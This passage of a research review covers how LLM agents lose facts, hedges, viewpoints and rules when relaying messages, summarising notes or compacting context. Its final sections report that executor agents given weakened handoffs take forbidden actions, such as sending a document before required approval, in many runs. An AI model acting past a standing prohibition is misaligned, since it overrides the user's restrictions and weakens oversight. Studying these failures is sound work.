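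The relays also followed their instructions. Unlike Zeng's nearly lossless relays, they had to choose the important parts, so an agent could reasonably leave out the 11% of residents who were undecided. But the information a summariser does pass on must still be accurate.

The example texts printed in the paper often fall short of that standard. One final version says the library project "faces significant risks", including a high probability of delay and budget overruns of up to 40%. In the original, these risks were the opinion of one councilman who had voted against the plan, and the 40% figure came from a different project, seven years before this one's completion date. A simple count of surviving items would presumably treat the 40% as preserved, just as a search for 50,000 would have passed the story about the rock. The same version also gives January 2024 as the start of work, although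 the article gave no year.

Ghafouri and Ferrara describe the process as compression without substitution, meaning that relays delete information without replacing it. Their evidence is that the texts became much shorter but stayed fairly close to the original in meaning, scoring about 0.78 on an automatic measure of similarity. But neither a word count nor a tally of the 26 items can detect invented details, and some of the printed examples contain several. One chain began with a short post by someone who was changing jobs and moving to Seattle, with 15 March as their last day at the old job. It ended with a person who starts on 15 March, is looking for housing in three named areas, and must live close to the light rail line. The paper prints only a few final texts, so readers can't tell how common such inventions were.

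### Certainty, viewpoints, arguments and emotion

Repeated relaying can make tentative messages sound more certain and, despite the quick loss of hedges, assertive messages sound less certain. In a second study, Ghafouri and Ferrara used ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners and body weight. The most tentative versions call the link speculative, and the most extreme calls it a mathematical fact. The versions first scored between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 0 to 10 scale of assertiveness. After 100 hops they had all gathered around 4.4, and the variance between them had fallen by 98.5%.

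Relaying made tentative texts firmer and dogmatic texts milder. The four most hedged versions gained 0.51 to 1.78 points, and the five most assertive lost 1.29 to 2.60. The half of the texts that started out more assertive still scored higher on average, but the gap shrank from 3.06 points to 0.25, so a reader at the end of such a chain could hardly tell a writer who was guessing from one who claimed to have proof. In the terms used by Perez and colleagues, this is a slope of about 0.08 and an attractor strength of about 0.92.

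A text can also reach a moderate tone by changing its claim. One of the hedged versions called any effect on calorie intake speculative and added that "preferences might simply shift elsewhere". A final retelling of that version says that people typically cancel out the saving by eating more later in the day. It is still cautious about sweeteners, but it asserts a specific mechanism that the original only hinted at.

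The third study used a balanced text about how organisations should handle personal data. It set out three viewpoints, introduced each as something people think, and acknowledged that every approach involves trade-offs. After 100 hops, the texts contained an average of 0.91 viewpoints out of three, counting a viewpoint as present if at least two of its keywords appeared. The share of texts that acknowledged a trade-off fell from 100% to 59%. Many of the final texts replaced the disagreement between people with numbered lists of factors to balance.

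A language model rated how far each text presented an analytical framework instead of people's viewpoints, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rose from 1.33 to 3.29 by the end of the chains. The final standard deviation was 1.88, close to the largest possible for that average on that scale, so most texts must have scored near one end or the other. Some chains therefore changed completely and others hardly at all. Perez and colleagues saw something similar with Llama 3, whose texts settled around two different levels of positivity. Chains may settle around more than one level, in which case an average describes few of the actual messages.

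For the fourth study, the researchers wrote four arguments about allowing apartment buildings in areas of single-family homes, and four about letting a controversial speaker appear at a university. Each set had two strong and two weak arguments, classified using earlier public opinion research and a language model's ratings. Every argument contained eight key phrases, and the researchers counted how many remained. When all four arguments in a set were relayed together in one text, the strong ones kept 25% of their phrases (about two of eight) and the weak ones 14% (about one). Arguments for and against the proposals kept similar shares overall (19% and 20%), so the relays showed little political preference here.

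A message that keeps two phrases out of eight may keep little more than a label. One final text about the speaker names free expression, educational value, physical safety and institutional reputation as four "pillars" that a university must balance, but gives no reason for any of them. A reader could not learn from it why safety might outweigh free expression, or the reverse.

Some arguments lost more of their wording when relayed with others than when relayed alone. The environmental case for apartments, a weak argument, kept 34% of its phrases alone and 14% with others, and the argument from the university's reputation kept 38% alone and 15% with others. The free speech argument instead kept more with others (27%) than alone (18%). Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that competition damages weak arguments more than strong ones. Across all eight arguments, however, the difference wasn't statistically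 significant ($p = 0.13$), so this is better treated as a plausible pattern in a small set.

The last two studies tracked emotion, using posts about leaving a job after five years. In the first, five posts started at different intensities, rated from 1 to 7. All five became less emotional, but they didn't settle at a common level. Over 100 hops, the most excited post fell from 6.75 to 3.65. The second most excited fell further, from 5.05 to 1.50, and ended up less intense than a post that had started out mildly pleased.

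In the second, each post expressed a different emotion, and a judge model named the main emotion of every later version. After 100 hops, it recognised anxiety in 96% of the anxious chains, anger in 94% of the angry ones and joy in 89% of the joyful ones. It recognised hope in only 32% of the hopeful chains, mostly because it labelled the others joyful, and disgust in only 4% of the disgust chains, most of which it labelled hopeful. This may be partly an artefact of the method, because the judge had to choose one of the five emotions and had no neutral option. A flat sentence about moving to Seattle for a new job might easily count as hope. A separate rating of how positive the texts were, which had a neutral midpoint, put the disgust chains close to neutral in one of the paper's tables and a little above it in another.

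When the final agent wrote for a human reader, the facts barely changed, but recognisable anxiety dropped from 96% to 27% and anger from 94% to 59%. Most of the lost cases turned into hope. The anxious posts moved to the positive side of the scale, so the missing neutral option can't explain this change. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest, but didn't test, that models have learned to equate being helpful to people with being positive. Whatever the cause, a single hop produced an emotional shift that a hundred hops under another instruction did not.

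### Why the losses level off

A natural first guess about a chain is that every hop does the same damage. Suppose each hop keeps any given item with a probability of 95%, whatever kind of item it is and whatever happened to the others. Out of 26 items, the number to expect after $n$ hops is

$$26 \times 0.95^{\,n}.$$

After six hops, 74% of the items would be left, or about 19. After 20 hops, 36% would be left, or about 9, which is close to what Ghafouri and Ferrara measured. After 100 hops, only 0.6% would be left and about six chains in seven would have lost every item, but the real chains still had 8.8 items.

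A lower constant loss rate doesn't fit the measurements either. Keeping 98.9% of items at each hop predicts the right number for hop 100 but about 21 items at hop 20, more than twice the measured number. The real relays lost most of their items early. A chain that lost one of its nine remaining items between hop 20 and hop 100 would still have kept more than 99.8% per hop over that stretch.

One fault in the model is the assumption that all items are equally fragile. Suppose instead that nine items are practically permanent and the other 17 have a half-life of two hops. The expected number is then

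$$9 + 17 \times 2^{-n/2},$$

which falls to about 11 after six hops and stays at 9 from hop 20 onwards. The measured half-lives, from a single hop to over 100, fit this picture reasonably well.

The other doubtful assumption is that each item's chance of surviving is independent of the other items. A relay picking out the important parts of a 195-word article has plenty to leave out. Once the message is down to 50 words, almost all of them names and figures, the next relay may well treat everything in it as important. An item would then survive partly because others had already been dropped. The fourth study gives this idea some support, since several arguments kept far more of their phrases when they were relayed without other arguments. Both explanations are probably true, and the published averages don't show how much each contributes.

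Either way, the chain ends at a message that the instruction leaves more or less unchanged, which is again an attractor, this time for content. Agreement among the later agents in a chain is therefore no evidence that any of them has the source's message. Comparing the message before and after hop 60 would show almost no change, even though two-thirds of the article had been lost long before.

Because the loss levels off as the chain grows, a loss per hop measured at one chain length also doesn't apply to another. Multiplying the loss from one hop by 100 would badly overestimate the total loss after 100 hops, and using the average over 100 hops would badly underestimate the loss at the first.

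Some chains keep losing facts, and others level off only after most are gone. When Mohamed and colleagues had models repeatedly rephrase news articles, with instructions to keep the full meaning, the factual score was still falling after 100 rounds. The multilingual chains levelled off only after losing almost all their factual content. In translations through French with the temperature near zero, the score fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, perhaps because the model had found a wording it could translate into French and back without further change.

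Ghafouri and Ferrara used one model at one temperature, and a hundred hops is far more than a message goes through in most working systems. In practice the early hops matter most, and the losses are steepest there. Ines's remark that she had "only seen two cases" is a hedge. About half of the hedges in the library article were gone after one hop, although the article contained only two.

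## What causes the loss: instructions, format, model strength and summaries of summaries

Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains lost two-thirds of a news article, while Zeng's strong relay passed on twelve facts six times and lost almost none. The two experiments differ in text, model, instruction and length, so only experiments that change one of these at a time can show which difference matters.

### Twelve facts, five formats, six hops

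Zeng used software to generate the relay briefs, which cover software migrations, computer emergencies and logistics. Each brief contains twelve facts, such as who owns a ticket, how many days remain or which step must come first. After every hop, a strong model answered twelve questions from the newest message alone, and a program compared its answers with the original facts. Recall is the share of answers that were correct.

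Every relay had to restate the complete handoff in one of five formats. One was JSON, a standard data notation that gives every value a labelled key. Zeng's version had six fixed keys: title, people, quantities, constraints, dependencies and prohibitions. Another was ordinary prose with a precision instruction, which required the relay to convey every fact and keep numbers, names and codes word for word.

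Zeng ran all five formats with a strong relay model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, and a weak one, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 that is small enough to run on a home graphics card. The table shows how each format might carry Ines's rule about the vendor summary, and how the formats did on the 50 briefs that both models relayed.

| Format | How it might carry the rule | Strong model: recall after six hops | Small model: points lost between hops 1 and 6 |
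|---|---|---|---|
| Free prose | Dana has to approve the vendor summary before it goes out. | 99.8% | 21.8 |
| Prose with a precision instruction | Do not send the vendor summary until Dana approves it. | 100% | 14.5 |
| JSON with fixed keys | "prohibitions": ["send vendor summary before Dana approves"] | 99.7% | 4.7 |
| Triples | (vendor summary, needs approval from, Dana) | 98.5% | 20.7 |
| Key–value lines | vendor_summary_approver: Dana | 97.7% | 14.2 |

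On the full set of 100 briefs, the strong model kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every format. The small model kept between 61.2% (triples) and 81.7% (precise prose). About 99% of its JSON messages were valid, so software that checked only the syntax would have accepted them, even though about a quarter of the facts were missing or wrong.

The small model lost more information when it had to convert the brief's prose into a rigid format, but once a message was in JSON, the model copied it more reliably than precise prose. After one hop, recall was 96.2% for precise prose, 80.0% for JSON and 76.5% for key–value lines. Over the next five hops, precise prose fell about 14 points to about 82%, while JSON fell only about 5 points to about 75% and moved from fourth to second among the five formats.

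Two of Zeng's results suggest that JSON's stability isn't just a result of losing its most fragile facts at the first hop. Key–value lines lost about as much as JSON at the first hop but then went on losing facts three times as fast. Of the facts that were right after the first hop, 94% were still right after the sixth in JSON, compared with 74% to 85% in the other formats.

Zeng suggests that the fixed keys give each fact a stable place in the message. With key–value lines, the relay makes up a key for each fact, and the next relay has no list to check it against. This is plausible, but only one of the five formats had fixed keys, and the small model had probably seen a lot of JSON in training. The experiment can't separate the effect of fixed keys from the effect of the model's familiarity with JSON.

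If each format kept losing facts at its current rate, JSON would overtake precise prose at around hop 9 or 10. Zeng warns that this goes beyond the data, and the estimate also depends on how loss is measured. Zeng's second measure counts how many facts still appear in their exact wording. By that count, precise prose fell from 94.7% to 81.5% and JSON from 84.2% to 80.0%, which would put the crossover at around hop 7. Losses tend to level off in longer chains, so neither estimate is very reliable.

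For the strong model, format affected token use more than recall. Precise prose kept every fact at 143 tokens per message, while JSON kept 99.8% at 194. The gap widens if we include the model's hidden reasoning, the text it generates before its answer, which the recipient never sees but the customer usually pays for. This reasoning took about 139 tokens per hop for precise prose and 574 for JSON. The one-sentence instruction for precise prose therefore did as well as a JSON schema, with roughly a third of the total tokens.

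Zeng's two models differ in maker, size and numerical precision, so the experiment can't show how strong a relay has to be. Many working relays probably fall between the two in strength. The strong model also graded the messages, but an incomplete run with another strong model gave similar results by the exact-wording count, which needs no grader. The briefs were short, packed with facts and all built from templates. Real handoffs are more rambling, and it is often less clear what counts as a fact.

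### A wrong name in the message

JSON resists change, but Zeng's test with a wrong owner's name shows that the format doesn't repair errors. Zeng inserted the name into one branch of each chain after hop 3 and left the other branch untouched for comparison.

The relays kept the wrong name about as often as the right one. The wrong name was still in the message three hops later in 97% of the JSON chains, all of the precise-prose chains and 83% of the key–value chains, the lowest figure for any format. In the untouched branches, the right name survived in 86% to 100% of chains, depending on the format.

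These percentages cover only the 164 of 200 chains in which Zeng could insert the error. The others had lost the name before hop 3, so there was nothing to replace. The test therefore included only the small model's chains that had kept this fact best.

The wrong name caused no detectable loss among the other eleven facts, but the estimates are imprecise, and in free prose a loss of up to 13 points remains possible. An owner's name is also an easy case, since nothing else in the brief depends on it. If a migration's start date were changed, a relay might also change the deadline to fit.

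### Passing on an analysis instead of the question

Accuracy does collapse in some other chains. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test covering many subjects. A single agent got 90.7% right, but the last agent in a chain of five got 22.5% right, no better than guessing among four options.

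Zeng argues that chains like this collapse because their stages transform the content, and the prompts support this. The first of the three agents saw the question and its four options, and had to write two or three paragraphs about what the question was asking and which fields of knowledge were relevant. Its prompt included the instruction "Do NOT answer the question" but did not require the agent to repeat the question or the options. The second agent received only this analysis and had to reason through the choices. The third received only the second agent's text and had to pick a letter.

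Suppose the question was which city is the capital of Australia, with Canberra as option B. In a good analysis, an agent might describe it as a political geography question that tests whether someone can tell a country's capital from its largest city. The next agent may guess that the answer is Canberra, but it can't know that Canberra was option B.

If this is the cause, most of the loss should occur at the first handoff, and it did. With two agents, and so only one handoff, accuracy was already down to 41.2%. It was 43.5% with three agents and 22.5% with five. The first handoff therefore accounts for 49.5 of the 68.2 points lost with five agents.

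Ao and colleagues also give a formula that allows for such uneven losses. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $M_0$ the information that the first agent has, and $M_1, \dots, M_L$ the messages that follow. If the loss is again logarithmic, and every reader makes the best possible use of its message, the total loss is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L} I(Y; M_{i-1} \mid M_i).$$

Each term is the information about the answer that is lost at hop $i$. No term can be negative, so the total loss never decreases as hops are added. The losses don't have to be equal, and a chain can lose nearly all the information at its first hop and none after that.

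A stronger model may not help much with such an instruction. With o4-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, accuracy fell from 89.9% for one agent to 37.0% for three. The five-agent result of 22.5% is less precise than the published margin of 1.8 points suggests, because that margin treats about ten runs of each question as separate questions. The result's difference from 25% is therefore probably not meaningful.

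Ao and colleagues also compared message formats on 50 of the questions. A three-agent chain that passed on prose got 58.1% right, while one that passed on four probabilities, one for each option, got 75.2%. Ao and colleagues credit the format for the gain. But the prompt for the prose chain forbade the first agent to answer the question, while an agent that writes probabilities has in effect answered it. Either the format or this difference in the first agent's task could explain the gain.

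In one condition of Zeng's experiment, covering 60 briefs, each strong relay had to write an analysis of the most urgent item and then reissue the whole handoff. Software removed the analysis before passing the message on. This made messages 24% to 53% longer to generate, but recall after six hops changed by less than two points in every format. Analysing a message therefore seems harmless as long as the next agent also receives the message.

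The direct test would be to rerun the chains of Ao and colleagues with a sentence added to each prompt telling the agent to copy the question and its options. Neither study did this, but accuracy would probably rise well above 22.5%. Heavy losses may also have causes other than transformation, since Zeng's small model was told to pass on everything and still lost up to 39% of the facts.

### Handing over what one has learned

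An agent that stops halfway through a long job has to pass on what it has worked out so far, which may not be much, whereas a relay given twelve facts only has to copy them. Yibo Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studied such handovers in 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules.

One of them shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps can be off, dim, bright or blinking, which indicates how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation, and the other completes it if the dials are right and the player has first made one other move. Nothing on the screen explains any of this, and the player isn't told the goal. Each attempt, or life, earns between zero and five marks. The next life has the same rules but a different starting position, so memorising a series of moves doesn't help.

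For every world, Liu had a note of at most 300 characters that stated all the rules. A reference model reached the goal in 95.8% of lives with the note and 0.6% without it. So when agents later fail to pass on the rules in 300 characters, it can't be because the rules are too long.

Liu compared a single agent that played eight lives and kept its whole history with a chain of eight agents that played one life each. Each agent in the chain read a note of up to 300 characters from the agent before it, played, and wrote a new note. All six models did worse in the chain. With four of them, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent did in its fourth life. With the other two, the eighth agent matched the single agent's third life or slightly earlier. The notes lost between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its history.

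The chain differs from the single agent in three ways: a new agent takes over, the history shrinks to 300 characters, and each note builds on another note. Liu tested two further arrangements to separate the effects of these changes. The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's average marks in lives 5 to 8 on the ten worlds where its loss was largest.

| Arrangement | What the player has | What the writer of the note reads | Marks |
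|---|---|---|---|
| One agent throughout | Its whole history | There is no note | 4.24 |
| New agent each life, full record | The screens and actions of all earlier lives | There is no note | 4.29 |
| New agent each life, note from the record | A 300-character note | The previous note and the record of every life so far | 3.47 |
| New agent each life, note from the last note | A 300-character note | The previous note and one life | 1.65 |

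Each row changes one thing from the row above it, so the total loss splits into three parts:

$$4.24 - 1.65 = \underbrace{(4.24 - 4.29)}_{\text{new agent}} + \underbrace{(4.29 - 3.47)}_{\text{compressing once}} + \underbrace{(3.47 - 1.65)}_{\text{compressing repeatedly}}$$

Changing the agent caused essentially no loss (−0.05 marks), since a new agent with the full record did as well as the original. Compressing the record once lost 0.82 marks. Writing notes from earlier notes lost another 1.82 marks, 70% of the total, and letting the writer read the full record recovered them.

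Access to the record recovered 82% of what was lost for GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the study, but only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. With Terra, compressing once lost about as much as compressing repeatedly. The model writing the summary has to find the rules in a long record, and a weaker model is presumably worse at that.

Both high percentages are exaggerated, because Liu ran the full set of arrangements on the worlds where each model had lost the most, and some of those chains will have done badly partly by chance. Across all 56 worlds, access to the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks GPT-6.1 Sol lost, or 61%. Astra's percentage also depends on which score the loss is measured from. Its fresh agents with the full record scored 0.49 marks more than the single agent, and measuring from their score lowers the recovered share to about 60%. Repeated compression still accounts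 for the largest part of the loss in both models.

### Why a stronger model only moves the loss

In Zeng's experiment, a strong model nearly eliminated the loss. In Liu's experiment, model strength affected only where the loss occurred. GPT-6.1 Sol lost only 0.03 marks on the 13 worlds it could solve alone within two lives, 0.62 on those it solved in its third or fourth life, and 1.01 on those it solved later or never.

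The loss is largest on worlds that are moderately hard for the model. A model that can work out a world in one life has a finished rule to write down, while a world that is too hard even with the full history leaves it little to pass on and so little to lose. The two strongest models lost most on the machine worlds, such as the one with the dials, where a player has to compare several situations to find out what an indicator means. The four weaker models hardly learned those worlds at all, and lost most on worlds that the strongest models found easy.

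A separate model read each note and checked which of the world's rules it stated correctly. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the share of rules stated correctly rose from 30% after the first life to 50% by the fifth, then stopped rising. When a note stated a rule correctly, the next note also did so 89% of the time, but a missing rule appeared in the next note only 14% of the time.

These two rates almost suffice to explain why the notes stop at half the rules. If $p_g$ is the share of rules that the note after life $g$ gets right, and one treats the few wrong statements as missing, then

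$$p_{g+1} \approx 0.89\,p_g + 0.14\,(1 - p_g).$$

Starting from 30%, this gives about 48% after the fifth life, and it settles at $0.14/0.25 = 56\%$, where each new note loses as many rules as it gains. The equation has the same form as the one for attractors in repeated retelling. A chain of notes could exceed this limit if fewer rules were lost or more were discovered. It already keeps nearly nine rules in ten, so the rate of discovery is the greater weakness.

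In the worlds where Liu graded both kinds of notes, those written from the full record stated 47% of the rules correctly, against 24% for the ordinary notes, and supplied a missing rule twice as often (16% against 8%). A reader model made these judgements. A second reader agreed with 91% of them, and the players' scores show the same pattern.

### Instructions that did not help

To test whether better instructions would stop writers from leaving out useful information, Liu tried three kinds with GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten worlds where it did worst. Each writer in the chain still saw only the previous note and one life.

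| Instruction to the writer | Length limit | Marks | Marks with the plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise the inherited note instead of writing a new one | 300 | 1.98 | 1.65 |
| Keep a ledger of what is confirmed, ruled out and still open | 300 | 1.57 | 1.65 |
| Keep the same ledger | 600 | 1.95 | 2.48 |
| Mark what one has verified, and record what one can't explain | 1,500 | 3.49 | 3.83 |

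Revising the note may have helped a little, but the gain is small next to the 3.47 marks that notes of the same length achieved when their writers had the record. The ledger did no better than the plain request, and did worse when given more room. Perhaps its headings left less space for observations. The precision instruction worked so well for Zeng because the message contained everything the relay had to keep, but no instruction can make a writer include a rule that it hasn't discovered.

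Longer notes helped much more than any instruction. With the plain request, the score rose from 1.65 at 300 characters to 2.48 at 600 and 3.83 at 1,500, but rose no further at 3,000 (3.65). Liu thinks longer notes carry raw observations that a later agent can use, along with the conclusions.

Allowing longer notes helped about as much as writing from the full record. For GPT-6.1 Sol, an ordinary note of 1,500 characters did slightly better than a 300-character note written from the full record, and for the other two models the two were nearly equal. Much of the damage from repeated compression thus depends on how tight the limit is. Real agents usually have far more than 300 characters for a summary, but they also have far more to summarise than a few dozen moves in a puzzle. Liu does not claim that losses of this size would occur in real work.

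### Iterated learning

Liu connects the result with the theory of iterated learning, which Griffiths and Kalish applied to the evolution of language in 2007. The theory describes chains in which each learner sees only what the previous learner produced. It predicts that the content passed along drifts away from the original evidence and towards what the learners already expected.

A short calculation shows why. Let $P(h)$ be the probability that every learner gives to a hypothesis $h$ before seeing anything. A learner receives some data $d$ from its predecessor and works out $P(h \mid d)$, the probability of each hypothesis in the light of the data. It then adopts a hypothesis at random with those probabilities, and produces new data for the next learner with probability $P(d \mid h)$. Suppose that at some point in the chain the probability that a learner holds $h$ is exactly $P(h)$. The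 probability that the next learner adopts $h'$ is

$$\sum_d P(h' \mid d) \sum_h P(d \mid h)\,P(h) = \sum_d P(h' \mid d)\,P(d) = P(h').$$

The distribution that matches the learners' initial expectations reproduces itself from one learner to the next. Under mild conditions, a chain also approaches this distribution from any starting point, so the quality of the first learner's evidence eventually makes no difference. Bartlett's transmission chains are an early example of this tendency.

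Liu's chains are a milder case because each agent also plays a life of its own, which adds new evidence at every step. On average, the scores were still rising at the eighth life. But as in the theory, no agent can compare its own evidence with that of its predecessors.

Suppose a lamp is dim in the second life, when the dial has to be at 1, and bright in the fifth, when the dial has to be at 3. Anyone who had both observations might suspect that the lamp indicates the setting. But the agent in the second life sees the dim lamp as one detail among many and has no reason to use any of its 300 characters to record it, so the observation is lost by the fifth life. This would explain why longer notes help and why a writer with the full record does so much better.

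People may do better at this in some settings. Liu's design follows a 2021 experiment in which Tessler and colleagues had people play unfamiliar video games. Eight people took turns at a game. Each had two lives, then wrote a message to help the next player. These chains improved about as quickly as single players who could restart as often as they liked. But a player in Liu's worlds always faces a new starting position, and many of the rules take more than one life to work out, so it is unclear whether people would lose less information there.

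### Unfinished code

A programmer or coding agent who takes over a half-finished job can usually find out what the last one did by reading the code and rerunning the tests, so the loss mostly causes extra work. KC and Budathoki (2026) call the additional effort caused by an insufficient handoff "handoff debt".

They interrupted coding agents at 181 points in 75 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems with tests for the solutions. At each point they froze the code and had a new agent continue. The new agent received either the code alone or the code with one of three records: the first agent's full log, a free-form summary, or a structured form with fixed fields for items such as the changed files, the latest test and what remained uncertain.

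The table shows results for two of the three successor models. A step is one action by the agent or one result from a tool.

| What the successor received | Qwen: median steps | Qwen: tasks solved | Devstral: median steps | Devstral: tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 99 | 46.4% | 175 | 34.3% |
| Full log | 41 | 52.5% | 73 | 49.2% |
| Free-form summary | 53 | 51.4% | 123 | 43.6% |
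| Structured form | 55 | 50.8% | 125 | 44.8% |

Any account of the earlier work saved the successor a good deal of effort. It had a smaller effect on the number of solved tasks, and for Qwen, only the full log gave a statistically clear gain. In 61 of the 181 cases the frozen code was already correct, so the successor only had to avoid breaking it. In the 110 cases where work remained and the first agent hadn't broken anything that used to work, successors given only the code solved between 14% and 24%, depending on the model, and the best kind of handoff raised this to between 24% and 28%.

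Successors took more steps with a short note, either a summary or a form, than with the full log, which suggests that the notes left out something useful. For Devstral the difference was about 50 steps. The summary and the form performed about equally well, so the form's fixed fields gave no clear advantage here. The log made the successor's first prompt much longer, with a median of 87,000 characters compared with about 10,000 for either note. Over the whole job, Qwen used fewer tokens with notes than with the log, but Devstral used more because it took so many extra steps to reconstruct what the notes had left out.

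Successors here could also recover part of the earlier work from the code itself. But of the 89 cases that Devstral solved with the full log, it failed 33 when it had only the code. Code-only successors did the most work when they took over just after the first agent had responded to a failed test. At that point, the files contain the latest change but not the failure that prompted it.

### Compaction

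KC and Budathoki studied one handoff at a time, but an agent that runs for hours may go through compaction repeatedly. In a common design, it keeps one running summary and folds each new stretch of work into it. As Liu points out, every summary is then written from the last one. That arrangement lost the most information in the experiment with the worlds, and an agent can lose information this way even when it works alone.

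Some losses are hard to see in the final result. According to Liu's account, *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) found that compression did not change the share of tasks agents finished but made them work more to recover what they had lost. Liu saw something similar in weaker models, which seldom reached the goal under any arrangement. Their losses showed clearly in the marks but barely in the number of completed lives.

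An agent can also lose the user's instructions. *Lost in Compaction* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the loss of instructions that a user gives once and that should apply for the rest of the session. Such an instruction is more like one of Zeng's twelve facts than one of Liu's hidden rules. The user stated it in full, so the agent doesn't have to discover it, and a summary can preserve it in a few words.

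But losing an instruction may do more harm than losing progress. A coding agent that has lost track of which file it changed will soon notice and can check. If the summary omits "Do not send the vendor summary until Dana in security approves it", the agent may not notice that anything is missing. It has the vendor summary, Colin's address and a tool for sending email, so it could send the vendor summary to Colin before Dana approves it.

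## Rules and prohibitions that lose their force

A rule can stop working without disappearing from the message, as happened to Ines's rule about the vendor summary.

The force of a statement is what it requires of the recipient. One can make this more exact by asking which actions a message leaves open. Let $A(m)$ be the set of actions available to someone who follows message $m$. Ines's message and the relayed version then compare as follows:

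$$A(\text{relayed}) = A(\text{original}) \cup \{\text{send the vendor summary now}\}.$$

The prohibition has lost its force because the set has grown. Sun and colleagues distinguish semantic availability (the information is still there) from operational preservation (it still restricts what the next agent may do). Their central claim is that the first doesn't guarantee the second.

A message can also gain force when agents relay it. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes handoffs that have room for only one action or answer, so one agent's best guess reaches the next as a settled instruction.

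A general tendency to avoid words like "must" probably doesn't explain why rules weaken when AI agents relay them. *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written and human text of several kinds. The AI text used "should", "have to" and "had to" less often than the human text, but it generally used the more formal "must" and "cannot" at least as often. The study covered freely written text, so the pattern might differ in relayed messages.

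### Five ways to weaken a rule

Sun and colleagues invented office tasks, each built around a blocker, a problem that forbids some action until someone resolves it. A reviewer with the full record identifies the blocker. A model then writes a handoff containing text, a recommended action and some status fields, and a separate executor chooses an action from a fixed list.

The researchers describe each blocker by four fields:

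- **Stop status:** the action is forbidden for now. Colin may not send the vendor summary.
- **Prerequisite:** what has to happen first. Security has to approve the summary.
- **Responsible authority:** who can lift the restriction. Here it is Dana.
- **Fallback:** what the recipient may do in the meantime. Colin could ask Dana for approval.

Ines's original message contains the first three, and Colin has to work out the fourth. The relayed version keeps Dana's name but reduces her approval to a look over the document and leaves out the instruction to stop.

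The main experiment had 1,296 runs with six model configurations. The reviewer identified the blocker correctly in every run, and the permissions never changed, so any weakening arose after the review. In the control runs, which carried the blocker forward directly, every blocker survived and no executor chose a forbidden action. The other runs put the handoff writer in a situation where it was likely to change the rule. The table lists the five kinds of change, with invented examples for Ines's rule.

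| Change | What Colin might read | Blocker deactivated | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression over several stages | "Vendor summary ready. Security: Dana." | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Fitting the rule into an existing plan | "Send the summary on Thursday as planned, and include Dana's comments if they arrive." | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Convergence on agreement | "Everyone agrees that the summary is low-risk, though Dana hasn't seen it." | 76.4% | 33.3% |
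| Deferring ownership | "Dana's approval isn't in. Whoever sends the summary can check whether it's needed." | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Precedent | "Dana approved last year's summary, so this one should be fine." | 38.3% | 24.2% |

A blocker counts as "deactivated" if the handoff no longer required resolving it before taking the forbidden action and also showed some sign of weakening, such as a missing field or a requirement reworded as a caveat. For four of the five kinds, the table shows the more damaging of two variants. The milder variants deactivated between 28% and 35% of blockers.

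Some of the changes in the study are easy to miss. In one case, an approval covered a particular support ticket but not copies of it. The compressed handoff left out the restriction on copies, so the approval seemed to cover them too.

### Why damage and forbidden actions come apart

Compression damaged almost every handoff, yet it led to about half as many forbidden actions as deferring ownership. Suppose that forbidden actions followed only from damaged handoffs, which is plausible because none occurred in the control runs. The share of damaged handoffs that led to a forbidden action is then

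$$\frac{60.8}{76.7} \approx 79\% \quad \text{for deferred ownership}, \qquad \frac{31.9}{97.2} \approx 33\% \quad \text{for compression}.$$

This is partly because deactivation is a broad measure. It includes handoffs that lack a required field even though a careful reader could still tell that the action was off limits. A compressed handoff may just be vague, which can lead the executor to choose cautiously. Deferred ownership is more dangerous because it leaves the executor to decide whether the rule applies.

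A surviving fallback probably helps too, because it gives the executor something safe to do. In the "restart state" condition, half of the handoffs were deactivated but all kept the fallback, and executors chose the forbidden action in only 1.4% of runs.

The comparison between compression and deferred ownership isn't entirely fair, because the model wrote a single handoff in the ownership runs but wrote out a simulated series of stages and the final handoff in one response in the compression runs. Applying the same calculation to every condition gives at least 63% for the single-stage conditions and at most 45% for the simulated series, so the setup may account for much of the difference. This "multihop" compression also did not involve separate relays, unlike Zeng's chains.

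In a smaller experiment, with 48 runs per procedure, the rate for compression varied widely. A light summary deactivated 25% of blockers but led to no forbidden actions, so checking only the executor's actions would have missed the problem. An ordinary summary over two simulated stages deactivated all the blockers, and executors chose the forbidden action in 54.2% of runs. With three or four stages, and wording that suggested everyone had agreed to deliver, they chose it in about 80%.

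### Putting the rule back

Sun and colleagues added different fields to damaged handoffs to find out which part of a blocker makes it effective. Each row of the table covers 64 runs with newly written handoffs. The wording is again an invented equivalent for Colin.

| Field restored | What Colin might read in addition | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 81.2% |
| Prerequisite | "Security approval is still missing." | 73.4% |
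| Responsible authority | "Dana in security has to decide." | 21.9% |
| Fallback | "Ask Dana for approval." | 10.9% |
| Stop status | "Do not send the vendor summary." | 0.0% |
| All four | All of the above | 0.0% |

The prerequisite result is the clearest evidence that agents can receive a rule and still break it. Every handoff in that row mentioned the unmet condition, but executors still took the forbidden action in nearly three-quarters of the runs.

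The executor's instructions partly explain this. It was told to treat the handoff as authoritative, to stop for an explicit blocker and to carry on despite a caveat. It could easily read "Security approval is still missing" as a caveat, but not "Do not send". A human in Colin's position who knew how the company worked would probably understand from either sentence that the message shouldn't be sent.

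Models seem to rely heavily on explicit words of obligation. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) tested whether models judged sentences to express an obligation. On one dataset, GPT-4o judged that 6% of sentences without a word such as "must" expressed one, compared with 99% of sentences with such a word. A relay that rewrites "must" as a polite suggestion may therefore remove the main cue the next model would use to recognize an obligation.

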